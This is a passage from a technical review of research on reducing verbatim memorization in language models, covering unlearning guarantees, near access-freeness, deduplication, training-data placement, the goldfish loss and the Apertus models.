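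The review also contains a new theorem about how deep forgetting goes. A model may seem to have forgotten something that a small change to its weights would bring back. To limit this, the tester takes a reference model, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to its weights many times, and records how well each noisy copy performs on the forgotten data. Now suppose that someone shifts the reference weights by a total distance of up to η and the tester adds the same noise. With probability at least q, performance will be no higher than a certain quantile of the recorded scores:

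Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 90% guarantee and a shift as large as σ, the tester needs the 98.9th percentile of the scores. For a shift three times as large, the tester needs about the 99.999th percentile, and estimating it would take hundreds of thousands of noisy copies. A larger σ makes the calculation easier, but enough noise will ruin any model, and a low score from a ruined model is weak evidence of what a careful attacker could recover.

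A second theorem extends the limit from the reference model to models that have gone through certified unlearning. The extended limit holds with probability at least e^−ε × (P − ζ), where P is the chance that a retrained model is within distance η of the reference. At ε = 2, this guaranteed probability is at most 13.5%, even if P is 1. Separate training runs of a large network usually end far apart, so P may be close to zero.

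Zhang and colleagues call their result a first step, which seems right. Their own experiment on a language model with 7 billion weights used only uncertified methods, and modest weight changes restored one model's seemingly lost ability to do a task.

### Near access-freeness

Near access-freeness limits a model's outputs and places no limit on what its weights contain. Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed it in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). To prove infringement in the United States and many other countries, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar. For each copyrighted work c, the definition therefore refers to a "safe" model trained without access to it. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every work c, prompt x and output y,

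p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_c(y | x)

If the safe model is very unlikely to reproduce the work and k is small, the actual model is unlikely to do so either.

The three researchers also found a way to build such models. The developer splits the training data in two and trains a separate model on each half. For every prompt, the combined system gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales these values to add up to one. If a novel is in only one half, the model trained on the other half should give its text a very low probability, which keeps the combined probability low. The method doesn't need noise, but the developer has to plan for it before training. It also fails if copies of the novel end up in both halves.

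Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a near access-free model can still allow verbatim copying. One proof uses repeated queries, since the definition limits each answer separately and small leaks can add up. Suppose k = 0.1 and the safe model answers every question with a fair coin flip. The definition then permits a model to give the correct bit of the training data 53.6% of the time. A user who asks for the same bit about a thousand times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time, and can then move on to the next bit. Cohen's theorem shows that, however small k is, some near access-free model lets a user reconstruct the entire dataset with probability above 99%. The number of queries is large but grows only polynomially with the length of the data.

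The other proof needs only one prompt. In the two-model method, the value of k varies with the prompt, and the limit becomes meaningless when the two models disagree completely. Cohen designed a training algorithm that stores each work under a description of its ideas. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so a user could innocently enter such a description, and the combined system would return the work word for word.

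Both proofs rely on models designed to fail, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many ordinary situations. Still, the definition can't guarantee that a model won't reproduce its training data.

### Attackers and copies

Differential privacy assumes the least about the attacker, who may have the weights, know every other training example and make any number of attempts. Certified unlearning allows the same access to the final model, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who kept a copy from before the unlearning. This is a serious limitation for open-weight models, which people may already have downloaded when a deletion request arrives. The theorem on depth also assumes that the attacker can move the weights only a limited distance.

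Near access-freeness is useful mainly against someone who sends a single prompt, chosen independently of the training data, to a system the provider controls. Anyone with the weights of both models could ignore the combined system and run only the model trained on the work.

Extra copies of a text are a problem for all of these guarantees. Under certified unlearning, if the developer leaves a copy out of the forget set, the retrained model is still trained on it, so matching that model no longer means that the text is gone.

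Cohen's work on copyright shows how demanding the condition can be. Cohen proved that differential privacy protects users who would have been very unlikely to copy a work if the model had never had access to it. But the proof requires that no more than one training item derive from any copyrighted work, so the data can't include both a work and a parody of it. The guarantee also gets weaker as the number of copyrighted works grows. Cohen thinks developers could assemble tens of thousands of suitable items at considerable expense, but calls doing so for pretraining "hopeless".

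## Experiments that change the training data

Every guarantee in the previous section gets weaker when text repeats, so developers can start by removing the repeats. They can also surround a sensitive passage with more text, move it earlier in training, or leave it out. None of these measures has a formal guarantee, but researchers have tested them by training similar models on different versions of the data.

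### Removing repeated text

Web datasets contain a lot of repetition, even after basic cleaning. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, even though C4's creators had already tried to remove repeated paragraphs. Lee and Ippolito's team wrote two tools to remove duplicates more thoroughly.

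One tool removes exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, keeping one copy of each. It joins the whole dataset into a single string and sorts every position in the string alphabetically by the text that starts there. Copies of the same passage end up next to each other in the sorted list, so the tool can find them in a single pass.

The other tool, based on a method called MinHash, looks for whole documents that are nearly the same. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and estimates the Jaccard index J, which is the number of runs that two documents share divided by the number that appear in either. With the team's settings, the chance of flagging a pair is

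1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that the tool flags a pair of documents is over 99% when their Jaccard similarity is 0.8, about 30% when it is 0.7, and under 2% when it is 0.6. The tool then compares the flagged pairs more carefully and removes the extra documents.

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on each deduplicated version, then generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.93% of the generated tokens belonged to a stretch of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The figure was 0.19% for the model trained without near-duplicates and 0.14% for the model trained without exact duplicates. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text.

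Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, drew a million samples from two of these models. The one trained on the original data produced about 1.43 million distinct 400-character stretches of its training text, and the one trained without exact repeats produced about 68,000, or 21 times fewer. The drop was so large because extra copies have a disproportionate effect, with a ten-copy passage appearing in the output about 1,000 times as often as a single-copy passage across the models they studied.

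Both teams mostly tested an attacker who samples without a prompt. Lee and colleagues also tried 32-token prompts from the training data. Even the models trained on deduplicated text copied more when the prompt came from a passage that originally had duplicates, so the deduplication tools had probably missed some. When Kandpal's deduplicated model did copy text, an attacker could recognize it about as reliably as without deduplication by comparing the model's token probabilities with those of another model.

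Neither team tested whether fine-tuning the models could recover memorized text. Deduplication should still help against someone who has the weights, because the model trains on the repeated passage fewer times, so there should be less of it to recover. This is an inference, and it assumes that the deduplication tools find the copies.

### Near-duplicates and mosaic memory

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a near-duplicate of a passage adds to a model's memorization of the original. They used a separate language model to write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and chose about half at random. For each chosen passage, they inserted one exact copy and nine altered copies into a public-domain book. They then trained four existing models, each with between 1 and 3 billion weights, on the books.

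To measure memorization, they used membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data without extracting it. They repeated the training with between one and ten exact copies, and looked for the number of exact copies, ν, that made the passages as easy to detect as the altered set did. Each altered copy was then worth

ρ = (ν − 1) ÷ 9

of an exact copy. In one run, with ten tokens changed in each altered copy, the set had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. Subtracting the one real exact copy leaves 5.36, so each altered copy was worth about 0.6.

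| How the altered copies differed from the original | Value of each, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token chunks | 0.83 |
| Reworded by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Reworded by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The ranges in the first two rows cover all four models, and the other rows are for GPT-Neo 1.3B. Reworded versions had a fairly small effect, which was larger when they kept more of the original word sequences. The models seem to have memorized wording rather than meaning.

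Near-duplicates also made extraction easier. The team gave GPT-Neo 2.7B the first half of each passage and scored its greedy continuation from 0 to 1 for similarity to the original. The average score was 0.34 after training on ten exact copies, 0.20 when nine of the ten had ten tokens replaced, and 0.11 after training on a single copy. None of these scores is high, so most of the text still could not be extracted this way.

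Ordinary deduplication misses many altered copies. If someone changes every tenth token of a 100-token text, no 50-token stretch survives, so exact matching finds nothing. Only about half of the five-token runs survive, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.35, far too low for MinHash to flag with Lee's settings. MinHash also compares whole documents, so it can miss a paragraph that two otherwise different pages share.

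Shilov and colleagues looked for near-duplicates in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose creators had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 sequences that still appeared about 1,000 times each and searched 5% of the data for altered versions. From this sample, they estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 token edits in the full dataset, and more than 20,000 within 50. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which differ mainly in the name and a few facts.

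They then simulated removing all text that shared a 50-token stretch with the original. For each sequence, about 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits remained. Each near-duplicate at that distance had more than 0.3 times the effect of an exact copy, so together they might have the effect of at least 750 exact copies. This estimate is rough because the experiments never used more than about ten copies, and nobody has checked whether the effects keep adding up beyond that.

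The sequences in this search were also chosen for being heavily repeated, so a private email or an obscure novel would normally have far fewer variants. An earlier search gives a better idea of what is typical. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences it examined in The Pile, the dataset used to train GPT-Neo, had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens replaced.

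A stricter filter that matches stretches of 20 tokens instead of 50 would catch more inexact copies, but it would also delete more useful text and leave gaps in the middle of documents. The tenfold and twentyfold reductions from the early studies are therefore probably too optimistic for text with many variants.

### The Hubble experiment

Text that appears 100 times on the web tends to differ from text that appears once, and may be easier to memorize for reasons other than repetition. This is a common weakness of studies that use naturally repeated text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided it in *HUBBLE* by choosing at random which passages to repeat.

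The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion weights), two amounts of training text (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. The standard version was ordinary web text, and the other added material between documents, including passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, court cases, chat logs and test questions. The team first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the added material, then assigned most items at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and they did not reduce the models' general abilities.

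The items assigned zero copies are a good control because they came from the same sources as the others and were left out at random. The matched comparisons described earlier use the same idea, but here the matching is built into the training run.

### Diluting sensitive text

Both corpora contained the same inserted items the same number of times, so each item was five times rarer in the larger one. On nearly every test, the models trained on 500 billion tokens showed a slower rise in memorization as the number of copies increased. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, and recommend diluting sensitive data with more training text.

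The direction of the effect is convincing, but the exact relationship is less certain because the experiment used only two corpus sizes. The larger corpus also meant a longer training run, which gave the model more time to forget between copies.

Dilution in a larger corpus did not protect text that was repeated many times. The team ran membership inference on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus of 500 billion tokens, using short passages from unpopular books. The score is the chance that the test ranks a passage from the training data as more likely to have been seen in training than one that was never inserted, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple test based on the model's loss scored 0.54 for one copy, 0.56 for four, 0.73 for 16 and 0.996 for 64.

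This test could barely distinguish passages seen once from passages never seen, which is encouraging for deduplication. It uses token probabilities, which anyone with the weights can read. The model may still have memorized a few single-copy passages well, which an average would not show. Kandpal and colleagues' best test identified 10% of single-copy passages while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of new text, although they applied it only to passages that the model had already generated.

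Extraction tests were less sensitive than loss measurements. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, the loss showed memorization after four copies, but exact extraction showed it only after 16. The researchers describe all their results as lower bounds.

Developers may also find it hard to reproduce the effect. Hubble held the number of copies fixed while the corpus grew, but a web crawl five times as large would probably contain more copies of *Harry Potter* too. Developers also usually train larger models on larger corpora, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorized text after fewer repetitions than the 1-billion-parameter ones. Dilution seems most useful for text that is rare in the original corpus and absent from the added data.

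Personal facts are harder to protect than exact wording. The team trained more models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of identical copies. At high repetition, the larger paraphrase-trained model was better at supplying personal details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. The mosaic memory results concerned the memorization of particular wording, so they are compatible with this finding. A model can learn a person's birthday from twenty differently worded pages, and no deduplication tool that compares wording would remove them all.

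### Text seen early or late in training

Wei and colleagues also trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, inserting the extra material only during one half or one quarter of training. When it appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of it, although checkpoints saved during training showed that the model had memorized the material and then forgotten it. When the material appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when it was spread throughout training. The team therefore recommends placing sensitive data early in training.

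*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* reports a similar recency effect in saved copies of OLMo 2 13B, a much larger open model. Text from the cooldown, the final phase of pretraining, was significantly easier to extract than earlier text, even though the model had seen it fewer times. The evidence is weaker than Hubble's in one respect, because the text was not randomly assigned to phases and cooldown data may be easier to memorize for other reasons. Still, it suggests that the effect is not limited to very small models. The effect is awkward for developers because they often save their best text for the end.

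Developers sometimes average the weights of several models to make the final one. The OLMo study also found that text was often easier to extract from these averaged models than from any of the models that went into the average, even though their losses suggested less overfitting. A developer who checked only the loss could wrongly conclude that memorization had fallen.

Other evidence on early text is mixed. Leybzon and Kervadec's *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering* found that memorization was highest near the beginning and at the very end of training, and that models tended to keep what they memorized early. One possible explanation is that text memorized early in an ordinary training run often appears again later, whereas Hubble's early passages did not. The developers of Apertus, an open model discussed in the next section, also reported a primacy effect. *Memorization Without Overfitting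 (2022)* found that larger models forget less, so the result from Hubble's 1-billion-weight models may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

The main concern with early placement is an attacker who has the weights. The model did train on the early passages, and the tests show only that it no longer favored them by the end of training. It may retain traces of them that a little more training would bring back. Hubble's models are public, so researchers could check this by fine-tuning them on some of the early passages and testing whether the others return faster than in a model that never saw them. Until someone does, there is stronger evidence that early placement protects against prompting than that it protects against fine-tuning.

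To keep a text out of the later stages of training, a developer also has to find all its copies there, and a developer who can do that could usually delete them instead. Early placement makes most sense for text that the developer wants the model to learn from but not recite, such as licensed books.

### Leaving text out

In principle, leaving a text out of the training data completely is the strongest protection. Developers can exclude protected works by training only on text that is licensed or in the public domain, but the model can still memorize that text. The models described earlier that recited thousands of tokens from Project Gutenberg were reciting public-domain books. A license to train on a newspaper's archive may not allow the model to reproduce the articles, and public-domain records can contain personal details.

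A restricted corpus may even increase memorization of the text it contains. It is usually smaller than a general web crawl, so each document makes up a larger share of the training data, and the developer may train on it for more passes to compensate. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes in a small model roughly tripled how often training text appeared in the output. No experiment here compares a licensed corpus with an ordinary one, so the size of this effect is unknown.

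The other way is to delete particular works from a general corpus. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. For every document, they gave the model the first 25 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 documents. The team then deleted those 50-token passages wherever they appeared and trained a new model from scratch.

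The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages, because the filter removed only exact matches of all 50 tokens and left near-duplicates in the training data. When the researchers searched the data for a random sample of the passages the models could still complete, they found near-duplicates of every one.

They repeated the experiment with stricter filters. The strictest deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage, and the model could then complete only about 1% of the targets. Many of these were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, whereas the passages it could still complete under weaker filters included things like famous quotations. The team found no case of a model producing a distinctive passage without either similar text in its training data or an obvious pattern to follow. The continuations were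 also only 25 tokens long, so lucky completions were more likely than in the standard test.

Excluding a text from the training data works about as well as the filter finds copies of it. A five-token filter is thorough, but using it to protect a whole library would remove too much, since phrases like "at the end of the" would match constantly. A looser filter misses variants, which the mosaic memory results show also contribute to memorization.

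Quotations are a particular problem for famous works, because a developer can delete every copy of a novel and still train on reviews, study guides and fan sites that quote it. Liu and colleagues ran another relevant experiment, though they designed it to study deliberate evasion of filters. They fine-tuned existing models on altered versions of texts too recent to have been in the original training data, including part of a New York Times article. When the versions contained only separate 25-token fragments surrounded by random tokens, the models mostly failed to reconstruct the text. With 100-token fragments, some models succeeded. When the versions covered a whole text but had about half their tokens replaced at random, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could complete the original exactly.

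If pretraining works the same way, short scattered quotations should let a model memorize the quoted lines but not the rest of the book. Long overlapping excerpts, or a scanned copy full of errors, would be much riskier. Hubble offers some support for the claim about quotations. Its 1-billion-parameter models memorized passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well, and its larger models showed only slight differences, so general discussion of a famous book did not seem to add much to memorization.

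Someone with the model's weights may be able to recover a text that was forgotten or diluted, but not one that was truly absent from the training data. This is an inference, since Liu and colleagues tested their retrained models only with greedy decoding. It should hold for a distinctive private document that exists in one place, but a developer could probably never be sure of having found every copy of *Harry Potter*.

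## Experiments that change the training objective or the network

A developer who can't find every copy of a text, or who wants the model to learn from it, can leave the text in the training data and change how the model trains on it. The goldfish loss leaves some tokens of each passage out of the training objective, so to reproduce the passage, the model has to predict those tokens without having been trained to predict them there. Memorization sinks set aside part of the network for repeated text, and the developer deletes that part after training. Neither method has a formal guarantee against memorization, so the evidence for both comes from experiments.

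### How the goldfish loss works

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed a small change to ordinary training. The model still reads the whole passage and predicts every token, but the training algorithm ignores some of the predictions. For a passage with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/|G|) × [G₁ log f(x₁) + G₂ log f(x₂ | x₁) + … + Gₙ log f(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

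Each G is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if the method drops it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. These ones and zeros form the mask. The method drops one in every k tokens, where k is a setting that ranges from 3 to 50.

A token dropped from the loss stays in the text that the model reads, so it still helps the model learn to predict the tokens that follow. But training never adjusts the weights to make that token more probable at that point. When the model later reproduces the passage, it can predict the missing token only from its general knowledge of language. If it picks a different one, the text no longer matches the original, and what the model generates next usually diverges from the passage too.

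This works only if the method drops the same tokens every time the passage appears. If it dropped a random quarter of the tokens each time, then over 50 repetitions the model would train on each token about 37 times, and the chance that it never trained on a given token would be about 1 in 10³⁰. Hans and colleagues found that random dropping protected text less well than consistent dropping, but they describe the difference as slight, which is less than this argument would suggest.

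Dropping every fourth token by position isn't reliable either, because the mask would fall on different words if the same news article started at a different point in another training sequence or followed a different headline. Hans and colleagues therefore base the mask on the preceding text. A hash function converts the previous h tokens into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same tokens. If the number is below 1/k, the method drops the next token. A repeated passage gets the same mask wherever it appears, except for the first few tokens, where the preceding text may differ.

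With h = 7, the model might never learn to finish the phrase "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power", because the mask would always drop the same word after the same seven tokens. A longer context makes this rarer, since few long sequences of tokens are common phrases, but it also makes the mask more sensitive to small differences between copies. Hans and colleagues chose h = 13.

### How much protection the gaps give

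Suppose a model has memorized a passage so well that it gives every token a probability of 0.999. Under ordinary training, its chance of reciting the next 256 tokens perfectly is 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 77%. If the goldfish loss drops a third of the tokens and the model can guess each of them with probability q, the chance becomes

0.999^(2n/3) × q^(n/3)

where n is the number of tokens. With q = 0.95 and n = 256, this is only about 1%. Hans and colleagues used this example to show how small uncertainties add up over a long passage. The same formula gives very different results when the share of dropped tokens is 2%, the rate that the developers of a large model later chose:

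| Share of tokens dropped | Easy gaps (q = 0.95) | Hard gaps (q = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 77% |
| 2% | 60% | 0.7% |
| One third | 1% | Effectively zero |

At a 2% rate, a 256-token passage has only about five gaps. These make exact recitation unlikely if they fall on names or unusual phrases, but they give almost no protection if they all fall on easily guessed words. The hash function places gaps without regard to how predictable the words are, so some passages will be better protected than others.

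Even at the low figures, an attacker who can sample repeatedly has a substantial chance of success, since 100 attempts raise a 0.7% chance to about 50%. These figures are for a worst case, in which the model has memorized the rest of the passage almost perfectly.

Short strings get much less protection. In the example with easy gaps, dropping a third of the tokens reduces the chance of exactly reciting a 16-token string only from 98% to 75%. A phone number might take up four tokens, which would give it about a 20% chance of containing no gap at k = 3 and a 92% chance at k = 50. The goldfish loss is therefore better suited to articles and books than to personal details, which developers can sometimes remove from the data by searching for their format.

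### The first experiments

Hans and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B under conditions that would force it to memorize: 100 passes on 100 Wikipedia articles of about 2,000 tokens each. The model trained in the ordinary way reproduced 84 of the articles exactly, while the one trained with the goldfish loss at k = 4 reproduced none.

The goldfish model had still learned a lot about the articles. Allowing for gaps, the word sequences its output shared with them were about twice as long as those from a model that had never trained on them. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the goldfish model scored 75%, compared with 97% after ordinary training and 5% for the model that had never trained on the articles. The researchers conclude that the goldfish model may leak paraphrases. A publisher worried about copying might accept that, but someone whose medical history the model can paraphrase would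 not.

The second experiment was closer to normal pretraining. The team trained models with 1.1 billion weights from scratch on 20 billion tokens, mostly web text, and inserted 2,000 Wikipedia passages 50 times each at random points. A control model trained on web text alone. With k = 3 or k = 4, the goldfish models' ROUGE-L scores on the inserted passages mostly overlapped with the control's.

The recitations also tended to fail at dropped tokens, as the theory predicts. At k = 4, 81% of the passages first departed from the original at a dropped token. At k = 128, only 41% did, so many recitations first went wrong at tokens the model had trained on.

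The goldfish models did about as well as ordinary models on standard benchmarks, but they learned more slowly because they got feedback on fewer tokens. Given equal feedback, the two kinds of model predicted new text equally well. At k = 4, a model has to train on 26.7 billion tokens to get feedback on 20 billion, about a third more. At k = 50, it needs only about 2% more, which helps explain why a developer might prefer the weaker setting.

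### Searching for the missing tokens

An attacker who knows about the gaps can try several words at each one and keep the version to which the model assigns the highest probability. Hans and colleagues tested this with a beam search that kept 30 partial continuations at a time. The attacker needed the beginning of the passage and control over decoding. The model trained at k = 3 still resisted extraction, but at larger values of k the search recovered more than greedy decoding did, and its advantage grew as k increased and the gaps became rarer.

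They also tried membership inference on 2,000 passages from the training data and 2,000 others from Wikipedia. One test used only the model's loss. The other, called zlib after a file-compression program, compared the loss with how far the program could compress the text, which corrects for text that is easy to predict anyway. These are the shares of training passages that each test identified while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others:

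| Training method | Loss test | zlib test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 99.75% |
| Goldfish, k = 4 | 8.45% | 88.5% |
| Goldfish, k = 3 | 3.45% | 69.5% |

The zlib test still found traces of the passages after training with the goldfish loss, although the loss test found almost none. This makes sense because the model trained on at least two thirds of each passage 50 times. Hans and colleagues advise against relying on the goldfish loss to conceal what was in the training data.

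### Larger models

Larger models memorize more easily, so a result at 1.1 billion weights may not hold for the models that companies deploy. Researchers later tested the method on existing Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. They continued training each model on Wikipedia, with groups of 200 long articles appearing once, four times or six times. Another 200 articles served as a control. The researchers then gave each model the articles without their last 50 tokens and counted how often the model reproduced those tokens exactly.

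After six passes, models with up to 13 billion parameters completed fewer than 1% of the articles on average, while Llama 2 70B completed 47% and Llama 3.1 70B completed 67%. The 70B models also completed about 5% of the articles that had appeared only once. The researchers warn that even perfect deduplication may not prevent memorization in models of this size.

The figure for a single pass probably overstates the danger. Wikipedia was already in the Llama 3.1 training data, so the single pass was an additional exposure. The articles also appeared in the last 50 steps of training, and the Hubble experiment described earlier found that models remember late text best. But these factors don't explain the sharp difference between the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models as easily, because all the models went through the same procedure.

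When the researchers repeated the experiment with the goldfish loss, the 70-billion-parameter models completed about as many training articles as control articles. The 405-billion-parameter model did nearly as well, but its score rose slightly with more passes. It had memorized more than 10% of the control articles before the experiment began, so it had probably also memorized some of the dropped tokens during its original training, and the goldfish loss can't remove earlier memorization.

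These tests used k = 2, which drops half of all tokens, or about 25 in a 50-token ending. They show that the method can work in very large models, but not whether a milder setting would. The 405-billion-parameter result also comes from a single run.

Xu and colleagues tested a much milder setting when they repeated their offset-effect experiment with the goldfish loss. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, dropping 2% of tokens from the loss and using a 50-token context for the hash. After 128 repetitions, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model had a ROUGE-L score above 0.95 for most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4.

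That is a large reduction, but unrelated passages score about 0.18, so the model was still reproducing some of the text. Memorization also still rose with model size and repetition. The team scored only greedy continuations, which are the easiest test for a method that relies on one wrong guess to throw off the rest of the output.

The goldfish models performed about as well as the ordinary ones on benchmarks, and the 8-billion-parameter goldfish model scored higher than its ordinary counterpart on most of them. The differences were small, and some scores were close to random guessing, so these results are good evidence that a 2% rate does little harm but weak evidence that it helps.

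### Apertus

The largest pretraining effort with the goldfish loss produced Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion weights from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) trained both on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They used a 2% drop rate and a 50-token context, as Xu and colleagues did, so the loss ignored about 0.3 trillion tokens.

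The developers also changed the data. They removed websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies from earlier crawls, and replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers in most of the data. They wanted protection in place before release, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it.

To measure memorization, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg in the training data between 1 and 128 times each. They gave the models prefixes of 50 to 5,000 tokens and scored the next 500 tokens they generated. Both models had average ROUGE-L scores of about 0.18, regardless of prefix length or number of repetitions. For the 70-billion-parameter model with 500-token prefixes, the average was 0.178 for passages not in its training data and 0.188 for those planted 128 times.

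Greedy decoding often made the models repeat themselves, which could have produced low scores even for memorized text. The developers also tried nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens. The output became as varied as the original books, but the scores stayed at about 0.18. These scores are averages, so they don't show what an attacker could get by sampling many times and keeping the best result.

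This is an impressive result for a model of that size. Xu and colleagues found that their larger models needed fewer repetitions for substantial recall: about 64 at 1 billion parameters, 32 at 3 billion and 16 at 8 billion. They suggested that an unprotected 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three. However, the Apertus team had no 70-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the protection came from the goldfish loss.

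Other factors probably helped. With a 2% drop rate, the first dropped token comes after about 50 tokens on average. If Apertus had memorized everything except the dropped tokens, its greedy continuations should often have matched the books for dozens of tokens before going wrong. Instead, the longest exact match averaged about six or seven tokens for passages planted 128 times, compared with about five for passages the model had never seen. The model had barely memorized the text between the dropped tokens, at least in a form this test could detect.

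Dilution is one likely factor, because the Apertus corpus was about 180 times larger than Xu's and the Hubble experiment found that the same number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus. Timing may also have mattered. The team stopped inserting the passages after 12 trillion tokens, so the models could have forgotten them while training on the remaining 3 trillion. Apertus is therefore good evidence that the whole training recipe works against simple prompting. Xu's smaller experiments are better evidence for the goldfish loss itself, because they compared otherwise similar models trained with and without it.

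Hernández-Cano and colleagues also compared passages planted during the first 9 trillion tokens with others planted between 9 and 12 trillion. Among the 5% of passages that the models memorized most strongly, the earlier ones tended to have higher scores, sometimes by 0.1 or more. Hubble found the reverse. They call their result a potential primacy effect and caution that the two sets of books may have differed in difficulty. Many of the most strongly memorized passages also had other copies on the web, so the planting dates may be a poor guide to when the models were trained on them.

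### Copies with different gaps

Only 22 of the 10,672 planted passages had a ROUGE-L score of 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from canonical works that appeared many times elsewhere in the training data. The most frequently memorized texts included Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. Some tables, recipe lists and contents pages also scored highly, but the developers attribute this to the models learning the format.

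The canonical works exposed a weakness that Hans and colleagues had anticipated. The mask depends on the exact preceding tokens, so a small difference in an earlier word or line break can change which tokens the method drops. The model can then learn from one version of a poem the tokens that were dropped in another. In the Gutenberg text, lines broke about every 21.5 tokens, while web copies often broke them elsewhere. The tokenizer can also split the same words differently when the spacing differs.

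At a 2% drop rate, two versions can be enough to remove nearly all the protection. One version leaves about five gaps in 256 tokens. If a second version has an unrelated mask, a token stays hidden only if both masks drop it, which happens to one token in 2,500, so the expected number of gaps falls to about 0.1. At k = 3, getting down to a single gap would take about five versions with unrelated masks.

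The 50-token context made this problem worse. Every 50-token stretch of the Gutenberg text contained at least two line breaks, so a copy without them would get a different mask almost everywhere. With the 13-token context that Hans and colleagues used, about 40% of the stretches would contain no line break and could produce the same mask in both versions. Xu and colleagues had tuned the 2% rate and 50-token context on books that were repeated verbatim, so their tuning couldn't have revealed this weakness.

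Hans and colleagues recommended standardizing the text before hashing it, so that invisible characters and similar details don't affect the mask. This should help with differences in formatting, but not with misquotations, scanning errors or different editions. A phone number that follows different sentences on different pages would also get a different mask each time.

The goldfish loss therefore adds the least protection for texts with many near-duplicates, which deduplication also struggles with. Unlike deduplication, it doesn't require a developer to find the copies first. It can also protect a document that appears many times in the same form, whereas the guarantee from differential privacy weakens with each copy.

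### Attacks that remain untested

No one appears to have published a fine-tuning or adversarial-prompt attack on a goldfish-trained model, although a limited search could easily miss one. This is a large gap in the evidence, because both kinds of attack have defeated post-training methods. In most tests so far, the attacker supplies a prefix and takes whatever the model generates.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text should not reveal the dropped tokens of a passage that exists in only one version, since the model never trained on predicting them. It might recover the stretches between them. These are only two tokens long on average at k = 3, but about 50 tokens long at k = 50, the length researchers usually require as evidence of extraction. A high drop rate should therefore protect against such fine-tuning much better than the rate that Apertus used.

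The probabilistic test described earlier would also be more demanding, because the tester supplies the original text before each new stretch, so the model can't lose its place for long. At a 2% drop rate, 36% of 50-token suffixes contain no gap. If a suffix has one gap that the model can fill with probability 0.4, and the model knows the other tokens almost perfectly, the whole suffix has a probability of about 38%, hundreds of times the 0.1% threshold in the books study.

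Apertus would be a good model for trying both, because its weights, intermediate checkpoints and planted passages are public. The fine-tuning test suggested earlier for Hubble's models would work on Apertus too.

### Memorization sinks

The goldfish loss is meant to keep a model from learning a complete passage. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, instead let the model memorize but try to control where in the network it does so. They developed their method, MemSinks, because memorized text is hard to locate in an ordinary model after training.

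They first showed why this is difficult. They trained a network with 344 million weights on 20,000 short children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons (the network's computing units) most responsible for the repeated text and switched those neurons off.

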